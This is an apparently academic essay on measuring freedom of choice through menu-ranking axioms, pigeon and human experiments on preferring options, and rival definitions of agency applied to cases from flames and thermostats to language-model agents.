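If closing a door reduces freedom, one would like to know by how much. Berlin thought that any method of counting a person's possibilities could only be impressionistic. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, tried to be exact. They proposed three axioms for comparing menus, where a menu is any set of options:

- Indifference between no-choice situations: all menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
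- Strict monotonicity: a menu with two different options offers more freedom than a menu with just one of them.
- Independence: if an option is on neither of two menus, adding it to both doesn't change how they compare.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms require menus to be ranked by the number of options on them, even though each axiom looks harmless on its own. For example, suppose the dishes are soup, pie, fish and rice.

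1. The menus {soup} and {fish} offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice. Add pie to both. By independence, {soup, pie} equals {fish, pie}.
2. The menus {pie} and {rice} are also equal. Add fish to both, and {fish, pie} equals {fish, rice}.
3. So {soup, pie} equals {fish, rice}. In the same way, every menu of two dishes equals every other.
4. By strict monotonicity, {soup, pie} beats {soup}. Add fish to both, and {soup, pie, fish} beats {soup, fish}. It therefore beats every menu of two dishes.

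The same steps work for menus of any length. Pattanaik and Xu themselves regarded the resulting rule as naive. To see why, suppose that one person can travel to work only by train, and another only in a red car. By the first axiom, they are equally free. If each can now also use a blue car, they are still equally free by independence. But the first person has gained a new way of travelling, while the second has gained only a choice of car colour. Similarly, if someone divides the right arm of the fork into nine narrow lanes that all lead to the same bowl, the creature has ten options instead of two under this rule.

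Independence is the obvious axiom to question, because it requires an option to add as much to a menu that already has a similar option as to one that doesn't. The first axiom also has critics, including Sen, who found it odd to say that a person who must choose among a bad, an awful and a gruesome alternative is as free as a person with three excellent ones.

Many repairs try to measure how different the options are. Suppose a boat can land on a river at kilometres 0, 1 and 2, or only at kilometres 0 and 10. The first set has more options but the second has a wider range, so one has to decide whether number or range takes priority. Adding a landing at kilometre 5 to the second set would also leave its range unchanged, even though it adds an option. Another approach is to group similar options together and count the groups. But if landings a kilometre apart are similar, then eleven landings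 from 0 to 10 form a chain in which each belongs with the next, and all eleven might count as a single option.

Empowerment avoids some of this trouble because it counts only outcomes the agent can tell apart. But the nine lanes to the same bowl would still count as nine if each had its own faint smell.

Another kind of repair considers the options' value. One might count only the options that some reasonable person could want, which would exclude the gruesome ones. To deal with the cars, one could count the fewest options that could be kept on a menu without any reasonable person losing anything. If some people prefer the train, others prefer driving, and nobody cares about colour, that number is two for {train, blue car} and one for {red car, blue car}.

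This works better than counting, but someone has to decide which tastes are reasonable. Using only the agent's own present tastes would avoid that problem, but then only the preferred option would count, and the prisoner could again become free by wanting to stay. For an animal, one might use the needs that members of its species have at one time or another, such as hunger, thirst and fear.

The value-based repairs bring freedom close to flexibility, since both now depend on the tastes that someone might have. Even simple counting can rank menus the same way as a concern for flexibility. Suppose there are ten dishes, and a diner expects to want exactly one of them tomorrow but has no idea which. A menu of three dishes has a three in ten chance of including the right one, and a menu of four has a four in ten chance. This diner therefore ranks menus by length alone, as Pattanaik and Xu's axioms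 require, without caring about freedom.

Gorno and Natenzon proved a more general result in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*. Any agent that never ranks a menu below a part of that menu can be described as uncertain about its future tastes and extremely pessimistic about them. So an agent's preferences among menus can't, by themselves, show that it values freedom. One also needs to know whether the agent is actually uncertain about what it will want. An experimenter can partly control this by giving an animal an extra option that it has no reason to use.

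### Pigeons and a key they don't peck

In *Freedom and knowledge*, Charles Catania (1975) tested whether pigeons prefer having a choice. A pigeon could peck either of two white keys. At unpredictable times, a peck on one white key turned on two coloured keys, and a peck on the other turned on only one. After a fixed wait, the first peck on any lit coloured key produced food, so both sides gave the same amount of food. The pigeons pecked more at the white key that led to two coloured keys.

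*Choosing to Choose* (Goldsmith, 2013) reports that the first experiment used three pigeons and a fixed wait of 20 seconds. Catania repeatedly moved the two-key side between left and right, and the pigeons' pecking shifted towards it after 20 of the 21 moves.

To test whether pigeons simply like more lights, Catania and Terje Sagvolden lit four keys on each side in a 1980 experiment. One side had three green keys and a red one, and the other had three red keys and a green one. Pecks on green produced food and pecks on red never did. The pigeons still preferred the side with three green keys, although both sides had the same number of lights and the same two colours.

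Catania also found that pigeons, at least in this apparatus, prefer informed choices to uninformed ones. When only one of two coloured keys produced food, they preferred pairs whose colours showed which key it was over pairs in which both keys were the same colour.

The pigeons in these experiments could use either of the keys that produced food, so the results don't show what an option contributes when it is never taken. *Free-Choice Preference When One Alternative Is Rarely or Never Chosen* (Catania, de Souza and Ono, 2005) tested this by offering pigeons a second key they had no reason to use. Five pigeons first learned that a green key produced food after 20 seconds, a yellow key after 40 seconds and a red key never. They could then peck to get either a green key beside a yellow one or a green key beside a red one. Each round ended with the first food delivery, so a bird did best to ignore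 the yellow or red key. The pigeons almost always ignored it. They got all their food from green, and Pigeon 41 never pecked yellow or red in any of these rounds.

Even so, their pecking shifted slightly towards the side with the yellow key. A typical bird made about 52.5 per cent of its pecks on the left white key when that key led to green and yellow, and 47.5 per cent when it led to green and red. Catania and colleagues compare this to the difference that might appear if one key produced food 52.5 times an hour and the other 47.5 times. The birds did not seem to be avoiding red, since the three steadiest pigeons showed no sign of disliking a red key when the alternative was a green key alone.

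The evidence is thin. Ten of the twelve shifts went in the expected direction, which would happen by chance about one time in fifty if each shift were an independent coin toss. But the shifts came from only five birds, one of which showed the preference only briefly, and the results leave out two pilot birds. One had equipment problems, and the other preferred the left key so strongly that this hid any other preference for a long time.

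Goldsmith repeated the 1975 design with six hens and found a similar result, with 38 of 42 shifts in the expected direction. The hens rarely switched between the two keys once they had them, so they mostly preferred a choice they didn't use. But the preference was weaker in two later experiments. The first of these stopped the hens from earning more of their food on one side than the other.

Pigeons sometimes prefer to have fewer options. In a 1981 experiment by Steven Hayes and colleagues, which Goldsmith describes, one side offered only a delayed meal of four seconds at the feeder. The other offered a choice between the same delayed meal and a shorter, immediate one. When the immediate meal lasted two seconds, the pigeons preferred the side with both and always took the immediate meal. As it became shorter, they began to take the delayed meal even when they had both, and they came to prefer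 the side that offered only the delayed meal. The immediate meal may have been a temptation that they were better off avoiding; a general liking for choice doesn't explain the result. If so, removing an untaken option can help an agent. Neither Kreps's theorem nor Gorno and Natenzon's covers a preference for fewer options.

### What people give up for a choice

People also tend to prefer having a choice. In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023), 58 people played a game for money. They first practised until they had learned how often each image paid. In each round of the game, they then decided whether to pick one of two images themselves or to press an image the computer had picked. When the best available image paid equally often either way, they chose to pick for themselves in 64 per cent of rounds.

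In the most striking rounds, one of the two images always paid and the other never did, while the computer's image always paid. Choosing therefore offered nothing to learn and no chance of earning more. People still chose for themselves 66 per cent of the time, although they earned slightly less because they occasionally pressed the wrong image. Their preference also stayed steady from round to round, whereas a preference driven by curiosity should have faded.

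A second experiment with 36 people measured how much reward they would give up to have a free choice. The better image in the free choice always gave a reward 75 per cent of the time. When the computer's image gave rewards equally often, people took the free choice in 68 per cent of rounds. This fell to 49 per cent when the computer's image gave a reward 85 per cent of the time, and to 39 per cent when it did so 95 per cent of the time. Munuera and colleagues estimate that people were indifferent between the two options when the computer's image gave a reward about 88 per cent of the time, so the free choice was worth, on average, about 13 rewards per hundred rounds.

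The same researchers estimated that 28 per cent of their subjects were sensitive to the worst possible outcome of choosing for themselves, and wanted the choice less as the risk grew. In a third experiment, where people's actions had less reliable effects on what appeared, they became less keen to choose after rounds in which the computer had picked. But those who had just chosen for themselves usually wanted to do so again, and they stuck with their previous choice whether or not it had been rewarded.

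These results and the pigeons' results may concern options in different senses. A pigeon with a green key and a red key has one rewarded option and one worthless one, and Catania and colleagues treat this as having no choice. People with one rewarded image and one worthless image valued choosing for themselves more than having the computer pick the rewarded image for them. They seem to have cared more about who chose than about how many good options there were. But in computer tasks run by Suzuki, which Goldsmith also describes, people's preference for choosing grew with the number of options, as long as these were rewarded at least as well as the single option offered as the alternative.

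### Does the preference show that the option matters?

Rats like saccharin because it tastes sweet, even though it contains no useful energy. Sweet things in nature usually do contain energy, so a liking for sweetness generally serves a rat well, and that liking extends to saccharin. A preference for having options could have a similar origin.

Suppose lamp-followers can go each day to either a fork or a path with a single arm, and the food at each place is as before. Those that prefer forks eat more often, so if offspring inherit the preference, it will spread. A descendant might then keep choosing forks even where the second arm never holds food, treating that arm as if it mattered because second arms had helped its ancestors get food.

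Catania and colleagues point out a difficulty for the idea that each pigeon learns to like choice because it has benefited from choice in the past. In earlier experiments, the preference didn't reliably grow with the number of keys, though one might expect it to if it came from experience of how useful extra options are. An inherited preference could be cruder, amounting to little more than favouring places with more than one thing to do. One could test the learned version by raising some pigeons in cages where the first key usually delivers food more slowly when a second key also delivers it. If these birds lost the preference, that would suggest that it depends on how useful options have been to them.

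Suppose the preference does have such an origin. The option could still matter to the pigeon, which might enjoy having the yellow key available as a rat enjoys saccharin. But that enjoyment can't depend on whether the key works. If someone had secretly disconnected the yellow key, Pigeon 41 would never have found out, because it never pecked it. It would presumably have kept preferring the yellow side, just as the woman with the locked kitchen keeps fasting. The bird was attracted to a yellow light that had signaled food during its training. A yellow lamp out of reach that had come on before food just as often might have attracted it equally well. Comparing the two would show whether the bird cared about being able to peck.

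On Berlin's view, disconnecting the key would still make Pigeon 41 less free, even though nothing it sees, does or prefers would change. If he is right, no experiment on the pigeon's preferences could detect the loss.

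## Whether informed choice is enough for agency

Few people would deny that Pigeon 41 is an agent, whatever the yellow key contributed. A lamp-follower built from a light sensor and two motors is harder to classify. It couldn't eat the food it reached, and nothing bad would happen to it if it went the wrong way every time.

Sharov requires an agent to have autonomy and goal-directedness as well as informed choice. Goal-directedness adds little, because an informed choice already has to depend on signs that bear on the agent's goals. The main additional requirement is therefore autonomy, and people disagree most about whether an autonomous agent's goals have to be its own.

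### What the definitions require

Some definitions don't require this. *Mind Everywhere* defines an agent as a system that can promote its goals, and its examples are cells, organisms, people and social groups. Sharov gave a similar definition in 2002 and applied it to robots and even computer programs. He now calls autonomous artefacts "dependent agents" and compares thermostats, cars and computers to the parts of a cell. People make these devices to support human functions, much as a cell makes ribosomes to build its proteins.

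Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), ask for much more. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system must mark itself off from its surroundings, without needing an observer to draw the line.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system must be a source of activity, and not just undergo what outside forces do to it.
- Normativity: the system must regulate this activity in relation to some norm, so that it can do better or worse.

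They combine these into a single definition, in which an agent is an autonomous organization that adaptively regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. They think even very simple precursors of cells could meet this definition, and they don't restrict it to living things.

Asymmetry is the hardest of the three to define. A cell supplies the energy for what it does when it pumps ions through its membrane, but asymmetry doesn't seem to require this. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with tiny movements, and gliding still seems to be something the bird does.

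In *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*, Farnsworth (2018) argues that agency requires an internal goal and organisational closure, in which the interactions among a system's parts produce the form of the whole. Farnsworth describes five steps by which organisms became more autonomous. They kept themselves stable, linked perception to action, selected among actions, developed cognition, and finally acquired a memory that supports a model of the self, which lets them evaluate actions in advance. Alternatives matter only when an organism selects among actions or evaluates them in advance, so on this account an organism can have some autonomy before it makes any choices.

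Abel and colleagues propose the simplest definition, without mentioning goals. They speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This means its observations must be able to influence its actions, and its actions must be able to influence its later observations.

### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases. The language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a request, writes commands for other software, and reads the results before writing the next command. The authors gave some of the verdicts themselves, and the others follow from their definitions.

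| Case | Sharov | Barandiaran and colleagues | Farnsworth | Abel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | No | No | No | Yes, if draughts count as observations |
| Thermostat | Dependent agent | No | No | Yes |
| Ribosome | Agent within a cell | No | No | Probably not |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess program | Dependent agent | No | No | Yes |
| Language-model agent | Dependent agent | No | No | Yes |

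All four definitions count the bacterium as an agent, because it keeps itself going and its swimming changes what it senses next.

A candle flame has something in common with agents, since it helps to sustain itself by melting the wax that feeds it. But it doesn't adjust how it burns when the wax runs low, so it fails Barandiaran and colleagues' regulation condition. Farnsworth's usual example of organisational closure is a whirlpool, which also maintains its own form but has no goal. The flame may still pass Abel and colleagues' test, because a draught bends it and its heat draws in air, which changes the next draught. Whether this counts as observing and acting depends on what one calls an input and an output.

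The thermostat passes the same test more clearly. Suppose a room is warm nine times in ten after a minute of heating, and cold nine times in ten after a minute without. The thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is cold. Its empowerment is the most information it could send to its next sensor reading by switching the heater, about 0.53 bit a minute. Someone who knows whether the heater has just been on can predict whether the room is warm, but will be wrong one time in ten. The thermometer therefore supplies about 0.47 bit a minute about what the thermostat does next, and this is the thermostat's plasticity.

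Empowerment is the maximum influence the thermostat could have on its later readings. Its actual influence is zero, as with the lamp-follower, because its readings completely determine what it does. If it made a random mistake one minute in a hundred, its actual influence would rise to about 0.025 bit. It would be strange if such mistakes made the thermostat an agent, so the conjecture works better with the maximum.

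The mirror relation that Abel and colleagues found between an agent and its environment raises another problem. If plasticity and empowerment are both above zero for the thermostat, they are also above zero for the room, so the room is an agent too. This symmetry is useful for proving theorems, but it leaves out the asymmetry that Barandiaran and colleagues require, so we can't use these measures to tell whether the thermostat or the room is acting.

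Barandiaran and colleagues had already doubted that correlations over time could establish who acts. They pointed out that such measures often assume that a system's statistics stay steady and that its effects are nearly proportional to their causes. Abel and colleagues cite them for the weaker claim that a machine whose inputs can't affect its outputs probably isn't an agent. The two groups seem to agree that an agent needs some influence in both directions, but they disagree about whether that is enough.

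The ribosome takes in triplets of genetic letters and adds the matching amino acids to a growing protein, so its output depends on its input. But the genetic message fixes the order of the triplets, and the amino acid that the ribosome adds doesn't change which triplet comes next. Its empowerment over its own input is therefore zero, unless the growing protein counts as something it senses. This doesn't matter for Sharov, who requires the ribosome to interpret a triplet as a command but doesn't require it to influence the next one. Barandiaran and colleagues could answer that the ribosome does this work for the cell, and that the cell builds the ribosome.

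### Whose goals?

The usual argument against calling the thermostat an agent is that it has nothing at stake. Its owner sets the dial to 20 degrees, and if the room freezes, the owner suffers while the thermostat is largely unaffected. A bacterium that fails to find food, however, starves. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* makes this distinction, listing goals that originate internally, such as an organism's goal of keeping itself alive, among the properties that separate organisms from machines.

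Barandiaran and colleagues make a related argument about identity:

1. A robot counts as one thing partly because people find it useful to treat it as one thing.
2. Those people must themselves be individuals.
3. If they too were individuals only because someone else treated them as such, we would need another observer, and then another, without end.
4. So some individuals must define themselves.

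They quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who wrote that an organism's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject". The argument is sound, but it shows only that some agents must define themselves. Sharov can accept this, because he holds that only the first and simplest agents emerged from nonliving matter and that parental agents construct all the others. A thermostat can then be an agent with a borrowed identity, as long as its makers have their own.

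He can also reply that hardly any creature chooses its goals. Evolution gave the bacterium its tendency to seek food and the rat its hunger. If an agent had to set its own goals, perhaps only people would qualify, and even they start with goals they didn't pick. A goal can also come from someone else and still guide informed choices. A guide dog, for example, uses what it sees to take its owner where the owner wants to go.

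The reply works against the demand that agents *set* their goals. It works less well against the demand that agents *maintain themselves* by pursuing their goals, because the bacterium does this and an ordinary thermostat does not. But suppose a thermostat had a battery that charged only in a warm room. It would keep itself running by keeping the room warm, and it would stop for good if it failed. It would then have something like a stake in the temperature, although its sensor, switch and rule would be unchanged.

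Barandiaran and colleagues could still exclude it because it doesn't make or repair its parts, and because its owner decided where it begins and ends. These are real differences from a bacterium, but engineers could reduce them step by step. A language-model agent could likewise help to sustain itself by earning money to pay for the computers it runs on, though people would still build and mend them. Self-maintenance therefore comes in degrees, and it isn't clear how much an agent needs.

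Van Hateren's *The Natural Emergence of (Bio)Semiosic Phenomena* argues that no arrangement of cogwheels can be an agent, however complicated. An organism that follows inherited or learned memory may be acting automatically, so this behaviour doesn't directly involve agency. Agency comes from what the organism does when memory provides no response. It then changes its behaviour at random, and makes larger changes the worse it is doing. To do this, it needs an internal estimate of its own fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction. In a bacterium, a shortage of nutrients might lower this estimate, which would be spread through the cell's chemistry rather than stored in any one molecule.

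A creature at the fork could use such a method to discover what the lamp is for. Suppose it has four possible rules: always go left, always go right, follow the lamp, or go against it. It uses one rule for a round of ten visits. If it eats at least eight times, it keeps the rule for the next round. Otherwise it draws one of the four at random. Because the lamp is right nine times in ten, a creature that follows it will fall short in only about 7 per cent of rounds. It will fall short in about 95 per cent if it always turns the same way, and in almost all if it goes against the lamp. In the long run it will follow the lamp in about 82 per cent of rounds, even though nobody selected that rule for it.

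This shows how chance and feedback can produce an informed choice. On van Hateren's account, though, the agency lies in the search, and the lamp-follower's reliable turn is one of the automatic parts. Informed choice would then be at most a product of earlier agency, and wouldn't show that agency is present now. That is hard to accept, because it implies that a creature is least an agent when it is managing best. Another difficulty is that a programmer could write the creature's search in a few lines. Van Hateren can reply that the program's score of eight meals doesn't estimate any real fitness, since the program doesn't reproduce. But that reply excludes the program because it has no stake in the outcome, so randomness explains little of what makes something an agent.

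### Two tests for agency

Two recent papers try to replace these arguments with measurements. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, begin with the point that behaviour can mislead. The best poker player at the table may lose because of bad cards. They propose to look at how a system transforms its inputs, and they sort systems into three classes:

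- A Class I system reacts to its present input and has no memory.
- A Class II system has a memory, but the rule by which it combines its memory with its input stays the same.
- A Class III system changes that rule in response to its own past activity.

They propose that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III isn't sufficient. By this test, informed choice is not enough, because an agent must also be able to change how it responds to a sign. The ordinary lamp-follower would not qualify, because it hatched with its rule and never changes it.

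Kagan and colleagues simulated one device from each class and fed it signals that rose and fell. The Class I device was a thermostat-like switch. The Class II device was a memristor, a circuit component whose resistance depends on past voltages. The Class III device was a memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity. When they plotted each device's output against its input, the switch produced two straight lines, because its output depended only on its present input and setting. The plain memristor produced a loop, because the same voltage gave different currents when rising and when falling, and this loop was the same on every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop drifted from cycle to cycle, and its output lagged further and further behind its input. The plain memristor's lag stayed constant, and the switch had none.

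These measurements separate the three devices, but we can conclude less from them about thermostats. The simulated switch followed an outside clock regardless of its input, whereas a real thermostat switches because of the temperature. Many thermostats also turn on at one temperature and off at a higher one, so their state between the two depends on what happened before, which is a form of memory. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I but "bang bang" thermostats, which also just switch between on and off, in Class II.

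The border between Class II and Class III is also uncertain, because it depends on how one describes the system. The adaptive memristor adjusts its sensitivity according to equations that never change. If its sensitivity counts as part of its memory, then its rule is fixed and it belongs in Class II. Many language-model agents are ambiguous in the same way. The model's internal settings stay fixed while it works, but the text it has already written affects how it responds to the next input, and one can call that text its memory or part of its rule. Sharov's separation of memory from state ran into a similar difficulty.

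*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) instead tests whether a system lasts and whether it can make a difference. Tsiokos made three measurements of a simulated system that moves around a ring. The system has a limited budget for its actions, and it can suffer damage and use resources for repairs.

The first concerns survival. One lists all the safe states, crosses out any state from which no action the agent has the resources to take is certain to lead to another state on the list, and repeats this until no more states drop out. For example, a robot's battery might hold three units and lose one at every step, and the robot might be safe as long as it has at least one unit. If its charger is broken, the state with one unit drops out first, then two, then three, leaving none. With a working charger, some states remain. In Tsiokos's simulation, 64 states remained in the full version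 and none did without repair.

Another measure is empowerment, restricted to actions that the system has the resources to take. A system with only one possible action scored zero, however much it moved. Over two steps, the system had about 1.66 bits of empowerment when the effect of a step to the left or right depended on its timing, and 1.12 bits when timing made no difference. Over a single step, both versions had about 1.05 bits. Making the steps more reliable also raised empowerment over two steps, from 0.73 to 1.34 bits.

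The remaining measurement is meant to show whether the system holds together as one object. Tsiokos takes a rough description of the system that leaves out its damage and checks whether this description settles down as the system runs. In one comparison, the description failed completely without repair and succeeded completely with it. Movement may explain part of that difference, because the description included the system's position and the version without repair always moved right. In another set of runs, the version without repair got a perfect score even though it had no viable states. So this measure doesn't yet seem reliable for telling whether there is an agent.

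Tsiokos also warns that an incorrect model can make a system seem to have control that it lacks. If an outside clock controls the heating in a room, but a researcher mistakes the clock's signal for the thermostat's action, the thermostat will seem to have 1 bit of control. The figure falls to zero when the researcher corrects the model. Kagan and colleagues' clock-driven switch invites this mistake.

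Neither test measures informed choice as a whole. Kagan and colleagues examine how a system transforms what it receives, but not whether its response affects the world. Tsiokos examines that effect without checking whether any sign guides the action, so the left-turner would pass the test for empowerment because it could go right. Neither test settles the dispute about goals. Tsiokos says that a system can have high empowerment and still be aimless, and Tsiokos chose which states counted as safe in the simulation.

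### Programs as agents

Unlike a thermostat, a chess program can compare moves before it makes one. By McCarthy's standard, it has options and uses them. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that this is still not agency, because agency is not a kind of computation.

Jaeger and colleagues start by distinguishing small worlds from large ones. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already specified what can happen and what counts as success. An organism lives in a large world, where cues are scarce and ambiguous and nobody has specified the problem, so it has to find out what is relevant before it can reason about anything. They hold that all organisms, including bacteria, do this by playing competing strategies against each other and switching between them as needed. They argue that algorithms can mimic this process but not fully capture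 it, because the organism's goals, its possible actions and the opportunities around it all help to produce one another.

The contrast fits the chess program well but the language-model agent less well, because people give such agents loosely worded requests and the agent has to work out which files or facts matter. Jaeger and colleagues say that algorithms can't identify or solve problems that their rules don't already encode, "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this claim hard to test. If a language-model agent solved a problem that nobody had foreseen, one could always say that its training had implicitly encoded the solution, just as one could say this of a bacterium's genes.

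The appeal to circularity does not settle the question either. The values of an egg and an adult insect also depend on each other, and a computer can easily solve for both. Jaeger and colleagues would say that organisms keep changing the terms of the problem, so nobody could write the equations down in advance. That may be true, but a process can follow simple rules at every step even if nobody could write it down in advance.

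Farnsworth takes nearly the opposite view of computation. He suggests that one could in principle represent the whole behavioural system of *Stentor*, the trumpet-shaped cell, as an algorithm and then build it in silicon, with circuits that embody the same information as the cell's molecules. He still agrees with Jaeger and colleagues that present machines are not autonomous agents, because he also requires a system to produce its own organisation. Sharov partly agrees with both sides. He follows the philosopher John Searle in holding that mind is more than computation, but he also thinks that computation combined with goal-directedness, adaptability and construction might yield artificial systems comparable in some respects to the human mind.

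Mendoza-Collazos and Zlatev (2022), in *A Cognitive-Semiotic Approach to Agency*, hold, unlike the others, that agency requires at least a minimal feeling of agency. This excludes every artefact and also bacteria, which they think are very unlikely to have a first-person perspective. On their view informed choice is not enough even for living things, and all six cases in the table fail.

Others reach the opposite conclusion about machines by asking only how a system functions. Frank Martela argued in 2025 that agents built on language models can meet a functional test of free will, and Christian List also thinks AI systems can meet such tests. On List's account, a free agent must act on goals, have alternatives, and control which alternative it takes. Suppose a language-model agent is repairing a program, and the best explanation of its behaviour is that it considered two repairs and made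 the quicker one. List's argument from indispensability implies that we should then accept that both repairs were options for it.

The test treats people and machines alike, which is a strength. But it shares the weakness of List's argument about people, because the computer's complete physical state may have allowed only one of the repairs. It also doesn't require the agent to have anything at stake, so a system could pass it and still be an agent only in Sharov's dependent sense.

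### Facts and words

A disagreement is often about the word "agent" if no discovery would end it, as with the thermostat. Sharov could agree with Barandiaran and colleagues about every wire in it, who built it, who set the dial, and what happens when it fails, and still disagree with them about what to call it. Mendoza-Collazos and Zlatev distinguish the agency that people have on their own from the "enhanced" agency that people have when they incorporate artefacts. They would say that the thermostat enhances its owner's agency, while Sharov would call it a dependent agent. Their position is closer to Sharov's than it looks, because both descriptions imply that the goal of a warm room comes from a person.

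The disagreement about bacteria is partly about a factual question that nobody yet knows how to answer, which is whether a bacterium has some minimal feeling. If a bacterium does, Mendoza-Collazos and Zlatev would have to accept it as an agent, whereas Sharov would call it one either way.

Jaeger and colleagues also disagree with Farnsworth on a factual question, whether algorithms can do more than mimic parts of what organisms do. A program that coped with new conditions as well as a living *Stentor* does, in tests that the programmer had not seen, would be strong evidence that they can. It would not show that the program was an agent, because both sides could still require an agent to make and maintain itself.

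Several of the relevant facts about the language-model agent can be tested. *Mind Everywhere* follows the psychologist William James in defining intelligence as the capacity to reach a goal by different means. To test for this capacity, one could block the agent's usual way of completing a task and see whether it finds another. One could also change a sign that matters to the task, such as an error message, and see whether the agent's next command changes accordingly. These tests would show whether the agent makes informed choices in pursuit of a goal, but not whether the goal is its own. To determine that, people would first have to agree on what "its own" means.

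Whether to call a system an agent would matter more if doing so meant that people had moral obligations to it. Kagan and colleagues deny that it does. They suggest that a system has moral status only if its agency is conscious, so their adaptive memristor could turn out to be a minimal agent and people could still switch it off without wronging it.
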